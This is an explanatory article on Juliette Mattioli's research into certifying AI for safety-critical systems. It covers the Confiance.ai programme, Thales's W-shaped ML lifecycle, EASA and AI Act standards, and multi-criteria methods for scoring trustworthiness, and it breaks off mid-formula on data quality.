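# Juliette Mattioli on trustworthy and certifiable AI for critical systems

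## Mattioli's career, Confiance.ai and the problem of AI in critical systems

Juliette Mattioli is an applied mathematician and a senior expert in artificial intelligence at Thales, the French aerospace, defence and security company. She studies what evidence would justify putting AI into equipment whose failure can kill people. Between 2021 and 2024 she did this partly through Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy AI for industry, and chaired its steering committee. She publishes mostly with co-authors, and some of her publications are Thales position papers, which give the view of a company that builds and sells such equipment.

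### Critical systems and certification

Thales' *AI for Critical Systems* (2025), by Mattioli and her colleague Christophe Meyer, defines a critical system as one whose failure can cause death, severe injury, environmental harm or substantial material damage. Its examples include aircraft, nuclear plants, medical devices and bank payment systems. Mattioli uses the word "critical" broadly. *IA de confiance* (2021), her slides for a talk that year, separates safety-critical systems, where a failure can injure or kill, from mission-critical ones, where it prevents a goal from being met, and business-critical ones, where it can ruin the firm that relies on them.

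Many of these systems must be certified before anyone may use them. Certification is an authority's formal finding, based on evidence, that a product meets the rules for its use. Qualification is a demonstration that a component, tool or system meets the requirements for its intended use. In European civil aviation, the certifying authority is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). It requires documents showing how the manufacturer specified, built and checked the aircraft, even if the aircraft has flown well in trials.

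Fateh Kaakai, a Thales researcher who often writes with Mattioli, points out in Thales' *Building Trustworthy AI for Critical Systems* that the flight control systems of commercial aircraft contain no AI, and that EASA does not currently envisage authorising it for the most critical functions. He considers AI suitable for other functions, such as decision support and object detection. He regards choosing where to use it as a first layer of safety.

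### Why machine learning fits badly

Three kinds of AI come up throughout Mattioli's work. In machine learning (ML), a training procedure adjusts a model's numerical parameters until its outputs fit a set of examples. Symbolic AI reasons over knowledge that experts have stated explicitly, as rules, logic or ontologies (structured descriptions of the concepts in a domain). Hybrid AI combines ML with symbolic reasoning, or with knowledge from physics and mathematics.

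Certification is a problem mainly for ML. A conventional requirement might be that a warning must sound if an aircraft descends below a certain height with its landing gear up. An engineer can point to the line of code that compares the height with the limit, and to the test that exercises that line. An auditor can trace the requirement to the code and test, or trace them back to the requirement, and will notice code that no requirement called for. But if the requirement is that the system must detect obstacles on a runway from camera images, nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels amount to an obstacle, so engineers train a model on labelled images. The model may have millions of parameters, none of which corresponds to a clause in the specification.

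Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022), in *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, identify two ways machine learning departs from conventional software development. The environment is often too complex to reduce to a clear set of possible inputs, and the developer supplies examples of inputs and outputs instead of coding the relation between them. They suggest that the training data, or the model's structure and parameters, could count as detailed requirements for the component. This view is useful, but it mostly shifts the work to checking the data. If training images are part of the specification, a missing or mislabelled image is a specification error that somebody has to find.

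Testing a model convincingly is difficult because the test data would have to represent every factor that influences it. Mattioli and colleagues estimate that this could take millions of samples in the worst case. In 2022 they considered formal verification (mathematical proof that a model has some property) and simulation promising, but research on both was at an early stage. The usual solution is to narrow the problem by defining an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which an AI component is designed to work. For the runway detector these might be daylight, a minimum visibility and a list of airports. This makes testing manageable, but the component offers no assurance outside those conditions.

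### From mathematics teaching to Thales

Mattioli taught mathematics in secondary school before she moved into industrial research. She received her doctorate in applied mathematics from the University of Paris IX Dauphine in 1993, for a thesis on inverse problems and differential relations in mathematical morphology. According to *Juliette Mattioli*, a profile in the French AI trade publication ActuIA, she did her thesis work in a research laboratory of Thomson-CSF, the electronics company that later became Thales. She was a research engineer there from 1993.

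Mathematical morphology analyses images by probing the shapes in them. Erosion keeps the points where a small probe B, moved to that point, fits entirely inside a set of pixels X, while dilation keeps those where B overlaps X. Sequences of these operations can remove noise, separate touching objects or pick out shapes of a given size. Mattioli's thesis combined morphology with neural networks to match patterns whatever their position, rotation or scale, according to *Juliette Mattioli* (2017), a biography by Team Digitale, the Italian government's digital team. In the same year as the thesis, she published a book on morphology with Michel Schmitt. She then ran a study for the French defence ministry on detecting non-cooperative targets without prior knowledge of them. Its algorithms combined morphology with (max,+) algebra, in which taking a maximum replaces addition and addition replaces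 multiplication.

Mattioli turned to symbolic AI in 1996 and led several Thales laboratories on symbolic and hybrid AI from 2001 to 2016, according to the biography attached to her 2024 talk at the Teratec computing forum, *Trustworthy AI engineering to design, deploy and maintain industrial AI-based systems*. Their subjects included decision support, operations research and the fusion of information from different sources. She joined Thales's technical directorate in 2010 and became a senior expert for the whole group in 2012. Team Digitale lists her field at that point as optimisation, decision and information fusion, and dates her title of senior expert in AI to 2017. She therefore spent most of her time as a laboratory head on AI that reasons over stated knowledge, which may help explain why her later papers treat ML as one technique among several.

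Her public roles began at about the same time. She was one of France's five representatives at the G7 innovators' conference in 2017. She was also a member of the #FranceIA mission, according to *Juliette Mattioli*, her page at Thales' speakers bureau. Since 2019 she has been president of the data science and AI hub of Systematic, a technology cluster in the Paris region.

### Confiance.ai

The French state had meanwhile taken up the certification problem. Its *Grands Défis* ("grand challenges") are public investment programmes for new technologies with large social and economic effects, and one of them aimed to make AI-based systems secure, reliable and certifiable. Of its three parts, one dealt with standards and regulation and another with evaluating applications. The third, Confiance.ai, supplied the technology, as Michel Morvan's white paper for the programme, *Towards the engineering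 of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems* (2024), explains.

The programme began in January 2021 with thirteen founding members. Nine were companies: Air Liquide, Airbus, Atos, Naval Group, Renault, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales and Valeo. The other four were research bodies: the atomic and alternative energies commission CEA, the computing institute Inria, and the technology institutes IRT Saint Exupéry and IRT SystemX. The state, through its France 2030 investment plan, and the industrial members funded the programme, which had a budget of €45 million over four years. Around fifty partners eventually took part, at Saclay near Paris and in Toulouse.

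The partners spent the first year surveying existing research and tools for data-driven AI. They then described industrial use cases, built software components for assessing trustworthiness, and wrote guidelines and an end-to-end method for designing, integrating and evaluating ML components. Generative AI was outside the programme's scope, but the white paper argues that some of the programme's results also apply to it.

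On 7 March 2024 the founding members presented the method and a catalogue of tools. CEA-List's *Confiance.ai Day* lists more than 60 evaluated software components, 30 of them developed within the programme, and 120 published documents. A slide in Mattioli's 2024 talk on defence AI, *Quels enjeux technologiques pour une IA de défense ?*, gives different figures, with 32 open-source building blocks, 26 more that belonged to the programme, and 34 methods and guides. The totals depend on the date and the definition of a component, so they give only a rough idea of volume and don't measure quality.

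The industrial trials are more informative. Air Liquide had a model that counted gas bottles for inventory but made mistakes at night and in rain or snow. The engineers removed water droplets and snowflakes from the images and converted night scenes to day, so that the model received the kind of picture it already handled. Precision rose above 98% with no further training. Renault's trial concerned an AI system for inspecting welds on vehicle frames. The system was known to be feasible, but quality managers hesitated to use it, especially on critical welds. This trial was the first end-to-end evaluation of the programme's tools for robustness, explainability and monitoring. Thales tried the method on detecting objects in aerial images. It added synthetic images to the training data, then characterised and monitored performance.

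The partners gave all of these accounts at an event they organised to present their results, and the Air Liquide figure does not include the starting precision. None of the three cases involves an authority certifying a product. They are evidence that engineers in different industries could use the method, but they do not show that a regulator would accept its results.

CEA-List names Mattioli as president of the programme's steering committee and Fabien Mangeant of Air Liquide as president of its executive committee. Paul Labrogère, the director of IRT SystemX, led the programme. Its results are therefore the work of a large group, in which Mattioli held a senior post and co-wrote several of the papers. Looking back that March, she put the human side first, saying that industrialists, scientists, data scientists and engineers had managed to work together. She also said that the group had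 overcome more scientific and technical obstacles than it had expected.

Confiance.ai ended in September 2024. The partners had announced a foundation to look after the results, and after a year of preparation this became the European Trustworthy AI Association, a non-profit created in Brussels in September 2025. Thales was among the six organisations that led the preparation. By November more than 30 organisations had joined, according to the association's *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025). The association maintains the methods and tools under open-source licences, trains engineers and runs public contests. More than a thousand submissions to one contest, on weld inspection, raised an aggregate trust score from 30 to 85.

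The association compares its task to the "software crisis" of the late 1960s, when programs outgrew programmers' informal habits and two NATO conferences helped establish software engineering as a discipline. The comparison is partly apt, because shared methods were the remedy then too. But AI techniques are changing while the method is still being written, and the association likens its work to that of Sisyphus. A separate project, *Confiance dans les systèmes d'IA* (CSIA, "trust in AI systems"), has taken over research on the newer techniques. SystemX's *Industrial and responsible AI* (2026) announced its launch in June 2026, with around ten industrial use cases in generative and hybrid AI.

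### What Mattioli means by trust

Mattioli has used much the same definition of a trustworthy product since at least 2021. The product performs its intended function, and it covers "everything it is supposed to do, and nothing more", as she puts it in Thales' article on trustworthy AI. Each part of the definition needs different evidence. Tests can support the claim that the product performs its intended function, but checking that it does everything it should depends on whether anyone wrote all of that down. "Nothing more" is probably the hardest part to show for ML, because an auditor could spot an unexplained line of code, but a trained network has no such lines to check. For example, a detector may score well on aircraft because it has learned to recognise the concrete they park on, and it will keep scoring well until an aircraft stands on grass.

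She adds that the user, the designer who debugs a system and the auditor who certifies it all have to understand its behaviour, and that a supplier's word that it works is not enough. They need different explanations. In Thales' *It is vital that humans remain at the centre of the decision-making process*, an interview from around the time of the Paris AI summit of February 2025, she gives the example of a digital co-pilot that recommends a manoeuvre. The pilot needs a short, plain explanation in time to decide whether to follow the advice. That explanation would be of little use to an auditor, who has to establish how the system behaves across its whole domain. Mattioli is willing to delegate some critical functions to AI under careful control, but she wants humans to remain at the centre of decisions.

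In her Teratec abstract, Mattioli calls trust "a design principle rather than an option" and asks for proof of trustworthiness. Given what she and her co-authors wrote about formal verification in 2022, "proof" makes most sense here as documented evidence from design, data and tests, with mathematical proof where possible.

### Thales's TrUE AI approach

Thales set up its own framework, TrUE AI, in 2019. *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems* (2026), a Thales paper with Mattioli as first author, spells out the name as transparent, understandable and ethical. Transparent AI shows users the data behind a conclusion, understandable AI can explain and justify its results, and ethical AI follows standards, laws and human rights.

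The name covers four requirements, which the company treats as prerequisites for qualification and certification. Mattioli defines them in her 2021 slides. She defines validity the way she usually defines a trustworthy product. Explainability means giving people justifications they can understand and that suit the context. Security means robustness and resilience under adversarial conditions, such as decoys and cyberattacks, and responsibility means compliance with ethical, legal and regulatory frameworks.

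The four overlap in practice. Mattioli and her Thales co-authors acknowledge that a changed input that produces a wrong output may come from an attacker or from unusual weather. The same weakness can therefore be a security problem or a safety problem, depending on the cause. The definitions also contain no thresholds. How robust a detector must be depends on what happens when it fails, so the requirement has to come from the safety analysis of the particular system. The W-shaped development lifecycle that Thales proposes begins with that analysis.

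Thales' later paper *Trustworthy AI* (June 2026) restates the framework for a wider readership that includes executives and lawyers. Kalina Genet, Edouard Roger and Clément Engel, who wrote it, cite Mattioli and Meyer on the technologies suited to critical systems. They expand the name differently, as transparent, reliable, understandable and ethical, and put much more under each heading, with fairness under validity, human oversight under security, and sustainability and intellectual property under responsibility. That breadth suits a statement of company policy, but the narrower definitions of 2021 are more useful to an engineer who needs something to verify.

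## The W-shaped engineering lifecycle and the standards for certification

The fullest account of how Thales would build an AI component for certification is its January 2026 lifecycle paper, which Mattioli wrote with Patricia Besson, Fateh Kaakai, Michel Barreteau, Rémi Blanchette and Fabien Flacher. It describes a sequence of engineering steps, each of which should produce evidence that an auditor can check. This section illustrates the steps with a delivery drone that uses a camera and a neural network to spot cranes, cables and trees. Thales mentions delivery drones only in passing, and the drone's details and figures here are illustrative.

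### From the drone to the detector

Engineers begin with the whole drone and describe its system operating domain, meaning every foreseeable condition in which it will fly. The authors admit that this step disrupts the habits of AI researchers, who often start from whatever data they have. There will be no evidence for any condition the description omits, so it has to include rare events and also combinations and sequences of conditions, such as low sun straight after rain, when wet cables glare.

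A hazard analysis then examines what happens when the detector fails, to determine how much error the drone can tolerate. Suppose the drone is allowed to miss at most one obstacle in a million encounters, and it also carries a radar that misses one in a thousand. If the two sensors fail independently, their miss rates can be multiplied, so the camera is allowed to miss one in a thousand as well. But a thin cable may be hard for both to detect, in which case their failures are not independent and the rates cannot simply be multiplied.

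The engineers next turn the detector's share of the safety target into ML requirements. The 2022 paper covers this step in more detail than the 2026 one. Mattioli and colleagues separate requirements on the model from requirements on the data, and every requirement passed down from the subsystem must lead to a model requirement, a data requirement or both. For the drone, a model requirement might set the percentage of cables that the network must detect at 40 metres. The matching data requirement would set how many images of cables the team needs, at what distances and in what light. Engineers may also have to add requirements, such as a minimum image resolution. They record the reason for each addition and send it back to the safety assessors.

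The specification ends with the operational design domain (ODD), which narrows the drone's operating domain to the part that concerns the detector. The team defines the ODD both top-down, from the system description, and bottom-up, from an analysis of the data. If the drone is supposed to fly in rain at dusk and no image shows those conditions, the team can collect such images, generate them, or forbid those flights. Forbidding them is probably the cheapest option, but the drone then needs a way to detect those conditions.

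### Training, verification and the target hardware

Mattioli and colleagues divide the data into three sets. The network learns from the training set, engineers use the validation set to tune settings such as the number of layers, and they keep the test set for the final assessment. The name "validation set" is confusing because in systems engineering, validation means checking that the requirements are right and complete. A good score on a validation set gives little information about that. The 2022 paper makes a similar point, that testing a network on the validation set has few links to the operational constraints in the specification.

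Engineers then choose an architecture, train the network, and often shrink it to fit a small computer. They can remove connections that contribute little (pruning), store the parameters with fewer bits (quantisation), or train a small model to imitate a large one (distillation). On the development platform, typically a computing cluster, they verify properties such as generalisation (performance on images the network has not seen) and robustness (performance on disturbed or unusual images). Each property needs a metric and a pass criterion. The Thales authors list simulation, tests of extreme cases, explainability analysis and a check on how much of the ODD the tests cover. The first V ends when the algorithm meets all its requirements on this platform. The algorithm then serves as the design specification for the second V.

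In the second V, engineers split the algorithm into software and hardware items for the drone's own processor. They rerun the original test set on that processor to catch implementation mistakes and incompatibilities with the hardware, and they add tests of worst-case execution time, latency, memory use and power consumption. At 15 metres per second, for example, the drone travels three metres during an extra delay of 200 milliseconds, so a detector that passed every accuracy test on the cluster could still detect the crane too late.

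### Where the W comes from

Conventional development follows a single V, with requirements and design down one side and integration and testing up the other. Thales' article on trustworthy AI calls the change from V to W "a small revolution". The W came from outside Thales, and the lifecycle paper cites EASA's first guidance on machine learning, from 2021, as its source. The paper takes its diagram from Confiance.ai and also cites an ML lifecycle for aviation products that Kaakai and others in an international standards group published in 2022. The Thales work mainly adds an extension to symbolic and hybrid AI and a discussion of what happens after delivery.

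The pipeline that Mattioli and colleagues described in 2022, after Confiance.ai's first year, has six steps: problem specification, data engineering, algorithm design, implementation, evaluation and verification, and deployment. These steps cover most of the W. The main difference is that the 2022 pipeline puts evaluation after implementation, while the W has a full round of verification both before and after implementation. With the W, if the drone's detector passes verification on the cluster but fails on the drone, the engineers know to check the implementation first. Mattioli and colleagues also gave little detail in 2022 on implementation and deployment, because these depend so much on the target computer. The second V adds some of that detail.

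The 2022 paper better explains how the steps should inform one another. It recommends quality control at every stage and passing on the findings, so that a known gap in the data changes the plan for testing the model. A team that follows the W as a checklist could fail to make these connections between steps.

### Why testing alone is not enough

A standard statistical calculation illustrates how much testing a strict safety target would take. If the detector misses an obstacle with probability p, the chance of no misses in n independent, representative encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is about 3/n when n is large, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. To show a rate below one in a million, the team needs about three million encounters without a miss, or about 4.7 million if there is one miss.

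Sharing the work with the radar relaxes the camera's target to one failure in a thousand encounters, which takes only about 3,000 clean encounters to demonstrate. But the team still has to show that the two sensors fail independently. Confirming the combined rate by testing would still take three million encounters, so the argument for independence has to come mainly from the design and physics of the sensors.

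Real trials are also less informative than the formula assumes. A thousand video frames of one crane are much closer to one trial than to a thousand, and test flights in good weather don't represent deliveries in winter. Mattioli and colleagues warn about test sets of millions of samples for a different reason, which is the number of factors that can influence the model. Five kinds of light, six of weather, ten types of obstacle and five distances make 1,500 combinations. Two more factors with ten values each make 150,000, and 100 images of each would be 15 million. Narrowing the ODD reduces this number but doesn't relax the 3/n bound within the conditions that remain.

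Tests therefore have to be one part of a larger argument. The 2022 paper discusses an attempt by the US Federal Aviation Administration, begun in 2016, to state what such an argument must establish. By 2019 the attempt had produced three "overarching properties". The intended functions must be correct and complete, the implementation must perform them under foreseeable conditions, and any part of the implementation that those functions do not require must have no unacceptable effect on safety. The third property is less strict than Mattioli's "nothing more", so a neural network has a better chance of meeting it. The drone's developers would have to prove only that anything superfluous the network had learned could not cause unacceptable harm.

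Mattioli and colleagues consider the properties too abstract to use for certification without further detail. They also point out that a model could remain a black box and still qualify if the safety assessment does not require explainability or robustness.

### Runtime assurance

Some failures will only appear in use. Runtime assurance means monitoring the system in operation and correcting or limiting it when it stops behaving as expected. The Thales paper describes monitors that detect when conditions leave the ODD, assertions that check the system's state, and recovery strategies that range from an alert to a backup or reduced functionality. The drone might detect fog from the low contrast of its images, slow down, and land if the fog persists. These functions must run within the drone's limits on computing power, energy and weight. In a swarm, the drones would also have to coordinate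 their monitoring.

The authors expect runtime assurance to do more of the work as systems become more autonomous, to compensate for what engineers cannot establish beforehand. This is a reasonable way to handle unforeseen conditions, but it has two weaknesses. A monitor that checks for departures from the ODD will not detect a missed cable on a clear day, because a clear day is within the ODD. Recovery also depends on having a safe action available, and an airliner on final approach has fewer options than a small drone, which can usually land.

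### Updating a certified model

After the drone enters service, a construction zone appears on its city route, with a type of crane that was not in the training data. In the paper's more urgent military example, an enemy covers its tanks with vegetation overnight, and a target detector trained on bare tanks begins to miss them. Engineers can retrain the model, but the new model is a different product, so the old model's test results no longer fully apply to it.

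The authors acknowledge that going through the entire W for each update is infeasible because of the time and cost. They call for research with certification authorities into incremental qualification, which would requalify a system in smaller steps. Incremental methods would formalise the trade-off between safety and the mission, and report the remaining risk to an authority such as a military command. A commander may be entitled to accept more risk to detect camouflaged tanks, but it is much less clear who could accept it for people living under a drone route.

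This is the largest gap in the lifecycle, and Thales has a commercial reason to want it closed. The same paper argues for selling AI as a service, with continual monitoring, retraining and redeployment, because fixed products perform worse as conditions change. Selling such a service for critical systems depends on a method of requalification, which does not yet exist.

The difficulty of requalifying a system depends partly on how it learns. The Thales position paper by Mattioli and Meyer defines four levels of adaptability in operation: at level 0 behaviour is fixed, at level 1 learning can change which of a known set of outputs the system chooses, at level 2 it can change the probabilities of those outputs, and at level 3 the system can produce new outputs or alter its own structure. Mattioli and Meyer also distinguish learning during a mission from updates between missions. Updates between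 missions are the obvious choice for the drone because they leave time to test and requalify the system before it returns to service.

AI tools might reduce the work in each pass through the W by drafting requirements, generating tests or writing code. The lifecycle paper advises against using AI both to write requirements and to validate them, since the two tools could make the same mistake. It also calls for a standard for qualifying such tools, comparable to the one aviation has for software tools.

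The paper reports no trial in which a team followed the lifecycle and measured its cost or the errors it caught. Confiance.ai's industrial trials come closest, particularly Thales's work on detecting objects in aerial images, but there seems to be no published comparison of a detector built this way with one built conventionally. The case for the W-shaped lifecycle therefore rests on its logic and on the record of similar processes for ordinary software.

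### EASA's guidance and rules

EASA would be the main judge of the drone's evidence in Europe, and it has not finished its rules for AI. In a September paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes four levels of AI. Level 0 gathers and analyses information automatically, with no link to decisions, and Level 1 assists a person. At Level 2 the system acts automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention in real time. The drone would probably be at Level 2 if a remote pilot supervised each flight, and at Level 3 if nobody did.

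Guidance is further along for the lower levels. The second issue of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2, including "learning assurance", EASA's term for evidence about how developers trained and checked a model. EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue in June that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3. Comments closed on 12 August.

EASA began formal rulemaking on 10 November 2025 with a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, drafted in response to the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them in September. The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, so it appears to exclude a drone that flies unsupervised. A second proposal is meant to apply the framework to particular areas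 of aviation.

According to the September paper, authorities should ask applicants how the developer selected and labelled the data, whether the tests cover abnormal and extreme conditions, and how the operator will detect falling performance after deployment. A team that had followed the W-shaped lifecycle would have answers to most of these questions. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations.

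### The draft aviation standard

Developers also need an industry standard detailed enough to work from. Aviation has had such standards for software and electronic hardware for years. Since 2019, a joint committee of EUROCAE, which writes standards for aviation equipment in Europe, and SAE International, a US-based engineering body, has been preparing one for machine learning (ML). EUROCAE's half of the committee is called WG-114, and SAE's is called G-34. The committee's first statement of the problem, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), outlines what a new standard would need to cover before ML could be used in safety-critical aircraft and ground systems.

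The standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983, is late. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from 1 August to mid-September 2025. At that time, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The committee's target for a companion document on use cases has also moved, from the second quarter of 2026 to 30 June 2027. That delay matters too, because the use cases could supply some of the worked examples that the Thales paper lacks.

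### The AI Act and its standards

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems in many sectors. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the supporting standards through a joint committee called JTC 21. Once the EU has listed a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

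Progress was so slow that the two bodies changed their procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets a standard skip its formal vote if the preceding enquiry is positive, leaving comments from the enquiry for the next version. The first standard to appear was EN 18286, on quality management, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents as a framework for governance, documentation and control of the lifecycle. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its listing in the Official Journal to 14 October. The standard would help an auditor judge whether the drone's manufacturer is well organised, but not whether the detector detects cables.

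Late standards were one reason the EU postponed the requirements, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Most of the Act does not apply directly to aviation. Instead, the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts aviation rules, so the EASA proposals matter more for the drone than the 2028 date does.

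### Mattioli's part in standardisation

Kaakai of Thales and Sandrine Serres of Airbus co-chair WG-114, and EUROCAE's list of the group's officers does not include Mattioli. Thales also contributes to a French defence standardisation group under the defence ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, and its procurement agency, the DGA, but the company does not name her as a participant.

No public record appears to place her in the AI work of AFNOR (the French standards body), JTC 21 or the European Defence Agency. This is only weak evidence that she wasn't involved, because standards committees often don't publish their full membership. Her documented contribution, through Confiance.ai and her papers, is to the engineering methods that a standard might draw on. Even in the lifecycle paper, Kaakai is the first author of the cited work on the aviation lifecycle, ODDs and monitoring models in use. The works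 it cites with Mattioli as first author are the position paper on critical systems and a study of how to assess trustworthiness.

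## Assessing trustworthiness and data quality

Taking a detector through the W-shaped lifecycle produces error rates, robustness tests, data audits and explanations, and somebody has to decide whether these are good enough. Mattioli's main work on that decision is a method she developed with seven co-authors in Confiance.ai. In *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment*, Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues (2023) concede that nobody can measure trustworthiness in the strict sense. Measuring a property means comparing it with a reference quantity of the same kind, as a balance compares a parcel with a kilogram weight, and trustworthiness has no such reference. One of the co-authors, Agnès Delaborde of the French national metrology laboratory LNE, had raised the problem a year earlier at a workshop on AI safety, where she described many aspects of trust as subjective or ill-defined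 and proposed assessing it by several criteria (Delaborde, 2022).

The 2023 method uses a draft ISO definition of trustworthiness, the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". It starts by rating each attribute of trustworthiness on its own scale. Some scales are numerical, while others only rank or classify.

### From attributes to a score

The method belongs to multi-criteria decision aiding, a family of techniques for comparing options that are each better in some respects and worse in others. The method has four steps.

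First, engineers arrange the attributes in a tree, with the overall evaluation at the root and directly assessable properties at the leaves. The 2023 tree has four main branches: technology (such as accuracy, robustness and security), interaction (such as usability and explainability), ethics (such as privacy and fairness), and the work of auditors, certifiers and other intermediaries. Explainability could also go under ethics, and the authors admit that their choice was arbitrary.

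The tree of trustworthiness attributes has changed more than once. Mattioli, Pedroza and colleagues (2022) sorted the attributes by engineering discipline. *AI Systems Trustworthiness Assessment* (Awadid, Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues, 2024), a review that Mattioli co-wrote, lists six groups: data and knowledge quality, dependability, operability, robustness, explainability and human control. These changes can affect the result of an assessment, because if a team splits the weight equally between branches, an attribute that shares its branch with ten others counts for less.

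Second, the engineers choose an indicator for each leaf. In *An overview of key trustworthiness attributes and KPIs* (*AI and Ethics*, January 2024), Mattioli and seven co-authors drew on surveys of quality measures to match attributes with indicators or assessment methods. For the delivery drone's cable detector, two obvious indicators are precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of real cables that it detects. (The 2023 paper mistakenly describes high precision, rather than high recall, as the absence of missed cases.) Suppose the drone encounters 100 cables and the detector raises 60 alarms, each correctly identifying a different cable. Its precision is 1 but its recall is 0.6, and the drone could hit any of the 40 undetected cables.

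Third, the engineers convert every indicator to a common scale, from 0 when a property is absent to 1 when it is fully satisfied. This conversion requires judgement, because a delay of 100 milliseconds might score 0.9 on a slow drone and 0.2 on a fast one. The authors recommend MACBETH, a technique in which stakeholders judge in words how much better one level of performance is than another, and an analyst derives a numerical scale from their answers.

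Fourth, the engineers combine the scores according to the stakeholders' preferences:

u(x) = F(u₁(x₁), …, uₙ(xₙ))

Here x₁ to xₙ are the raw results for the n attributes, such as a recall of 0.6 or a delay of 100 milliseconds. Each utility function uᵢ converts one raw result to a score between 0 and 1. The aggregation function F combines those scores into u(x), the overall level of satisfaction. F must give 0 when every score is 0 and 1 when every score is 1, and it must never fall when a score rises. The average and the minimum both meet these conditions, so engineers have a lot of freedom in choosing F.

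### Attributes that interact

The most common way to combine the attribute scores is a weighted sum. Mattioli and colleagues consider this a major limitation, because a weighted sum treats the attributes as independent when they often interact. Suppose system A scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for robustness, and system B scores 0.7 for both. With equal weights, both get 0.7 overall, but a safety engineer might well prefer B, since A's accuracy is of little use if it disappears in rain or glare.

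Changing the weights doesn't solve this. Enough weight on robustness ranks B above A, but it also ranks B below a system C that scores 0.5 for accuracy and 0.9 for robustness. No choice of weights ranks B above both A and C, so a weighted sum cannot represent a preference for balanced scores.

The Choquet integral, which the authors suggest instead, can do so. It gives a weight to every combination of attributes as well as to each attribute alone. Suppose accuracy and robustness each have a weight of 0.3 alone, and the pair has a weight of 1. The calculation takes the level that both attributes reach and multiplies it by the pair's weight. It then multiplies the better attribute's excess over that level by that attribute's own weight:

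A: 0.5 × 1 + (0.9 − 0.5) × 0.3 = 0.62

B: 0.7 × 1 + (0.7 − 0.7) × 0.3 = 0.70

System C also gets 0.62, so B comes first.

In this example the two attributes together weigh more than the sum of their separate weights. Rindone calls this synergy in a thesis on combining criteria. Criteria can also be redundant, meaning they overlap and the pair weighs less than the sum of its parts. If each attribute had a weight of 0.7 alone, A would score 0.78 and beat B. The team therefore has to know how its attributes interact before it can choose the weights. For six attributes it has to choose 62 weights, one for every combination except the empty set and the full set, while a weighted sum needs only six. It would be hard to justify all 62 to an auditor.

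### Work on aggregation since 2023

The 2023 paper describes aggregation as "work in progress". Mattioli, Gonzalez and colleagues returned to it in November 2024 in *Leveraging Tropical Algebra to Assess Trustworthy AI*. Tropical algebra replaces ordinary arithmetic operations with others, typically the maximum or minimum of two numbers. *Algebraic solution to constrained bi-criteria decision problem of rating alternatives* (2019) applies it to a related problem, rating options by comparing them in pairs under two criteria. Mattioli had used a tropical algebra, the (max,+) algebra, for target detection early in her career.

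Such operations might appeal to a safety engineer because, with the minimum for example, a strong attribute cannot make up for a weak one. The minimum gives A 0.5 and B 0.7. But it also gives 0.5 to a system with scores of 0.5 and 1, so engineers get no credit for improving anything except the weakest attribute. Mattioli and colleagues illustrated their approach on ML with a scheme called RUM (robustness, uncertainty and monitoring).

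The organisers of the weld-inspection contest used a simpler formula. *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol* (2025) defines it as a weighted mean of six scores: performance (0.3), robustness (0.25), detecting unusable images (0.2), estimating uncertainty (0.15), generalising to new types of weld (0.05) and coping with gradual drift in the images (0.05). The organisers rescaled the scores so that an entry that always answered "unknown" would get about 10, and one with roughly 3% errors about 90. The rise in the contest's trust score from 30 to 85 therefore shows real progress on the organisers' own scale, but it doesn't give a failure rate that a safety assessor could use.

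The fourth step is unsettled even among people who worked on it together. Martin Gonzalez, a co-author of the tropical algebra paper, has since moved further from a single score. In *Introducing RUM*, Gonzalez, Cantat and Pasini (2025) present the scheme as a framework for a component's whole life, with new trust metrics, many of them "non-aggregative". Thales's lifecycle paper of January 2026 still describes assessment as scoring attributes, usually by combining elementary scores.

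### Data as requirements

If training data count as requirements, as Mattioli and her co-authors suggested in 2022, the team needs a specification for the images themselves.

Mattioli and colleagues derive that specification from the ODD. Engineers turn the ODD into a list of attributes that describe each image, such as light, weather, distance and type of cable, and then sample along each one. The specification also states which data are mandatory, how the team should collect them and what checks they must pass. For the drone, it might require 500 images of wet cables at dusk, at distances of 20 to 60 metres.

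Awadid and colleagues point out that nobody can assess the trustworthiness attributes unless the operational design domain (ODD) is clear. Many AI prototypes have only a vague ODD, consisting of whatever the training data happen to cover. Checking coverage is then circular, because a data set always covers an ODD inferred from it. For example, the check would not show a team that it had forgotten to collect images at dusk.

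Mattioli's 2022 paper with P.-O. Robic and E. Jesson, *Information Quality: the cornerstone for AI-based Industry 4.0*, concerns factories that link machines, sensors and software. The 2023 paper cites it on the history of data quality. Researchers have studied data quality for decades, but mainly for operational databases and data warehouses. Machine learning has revived interest in the subject, but there is no consensus on which characteristics matter. One classification the 2022 paper discusses has eight groups, including accuracy, completeness, readability and the reputation of the source.

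### Formulas and standards for data quality

Mattioli and colleagues give formulas for several of these characteristics. Each produces a score between 0 and 1, as the third step of their method requires. Completeness is the share of items that are present:

completeness = (γ(d₁) + … + γ(d_N)) / N

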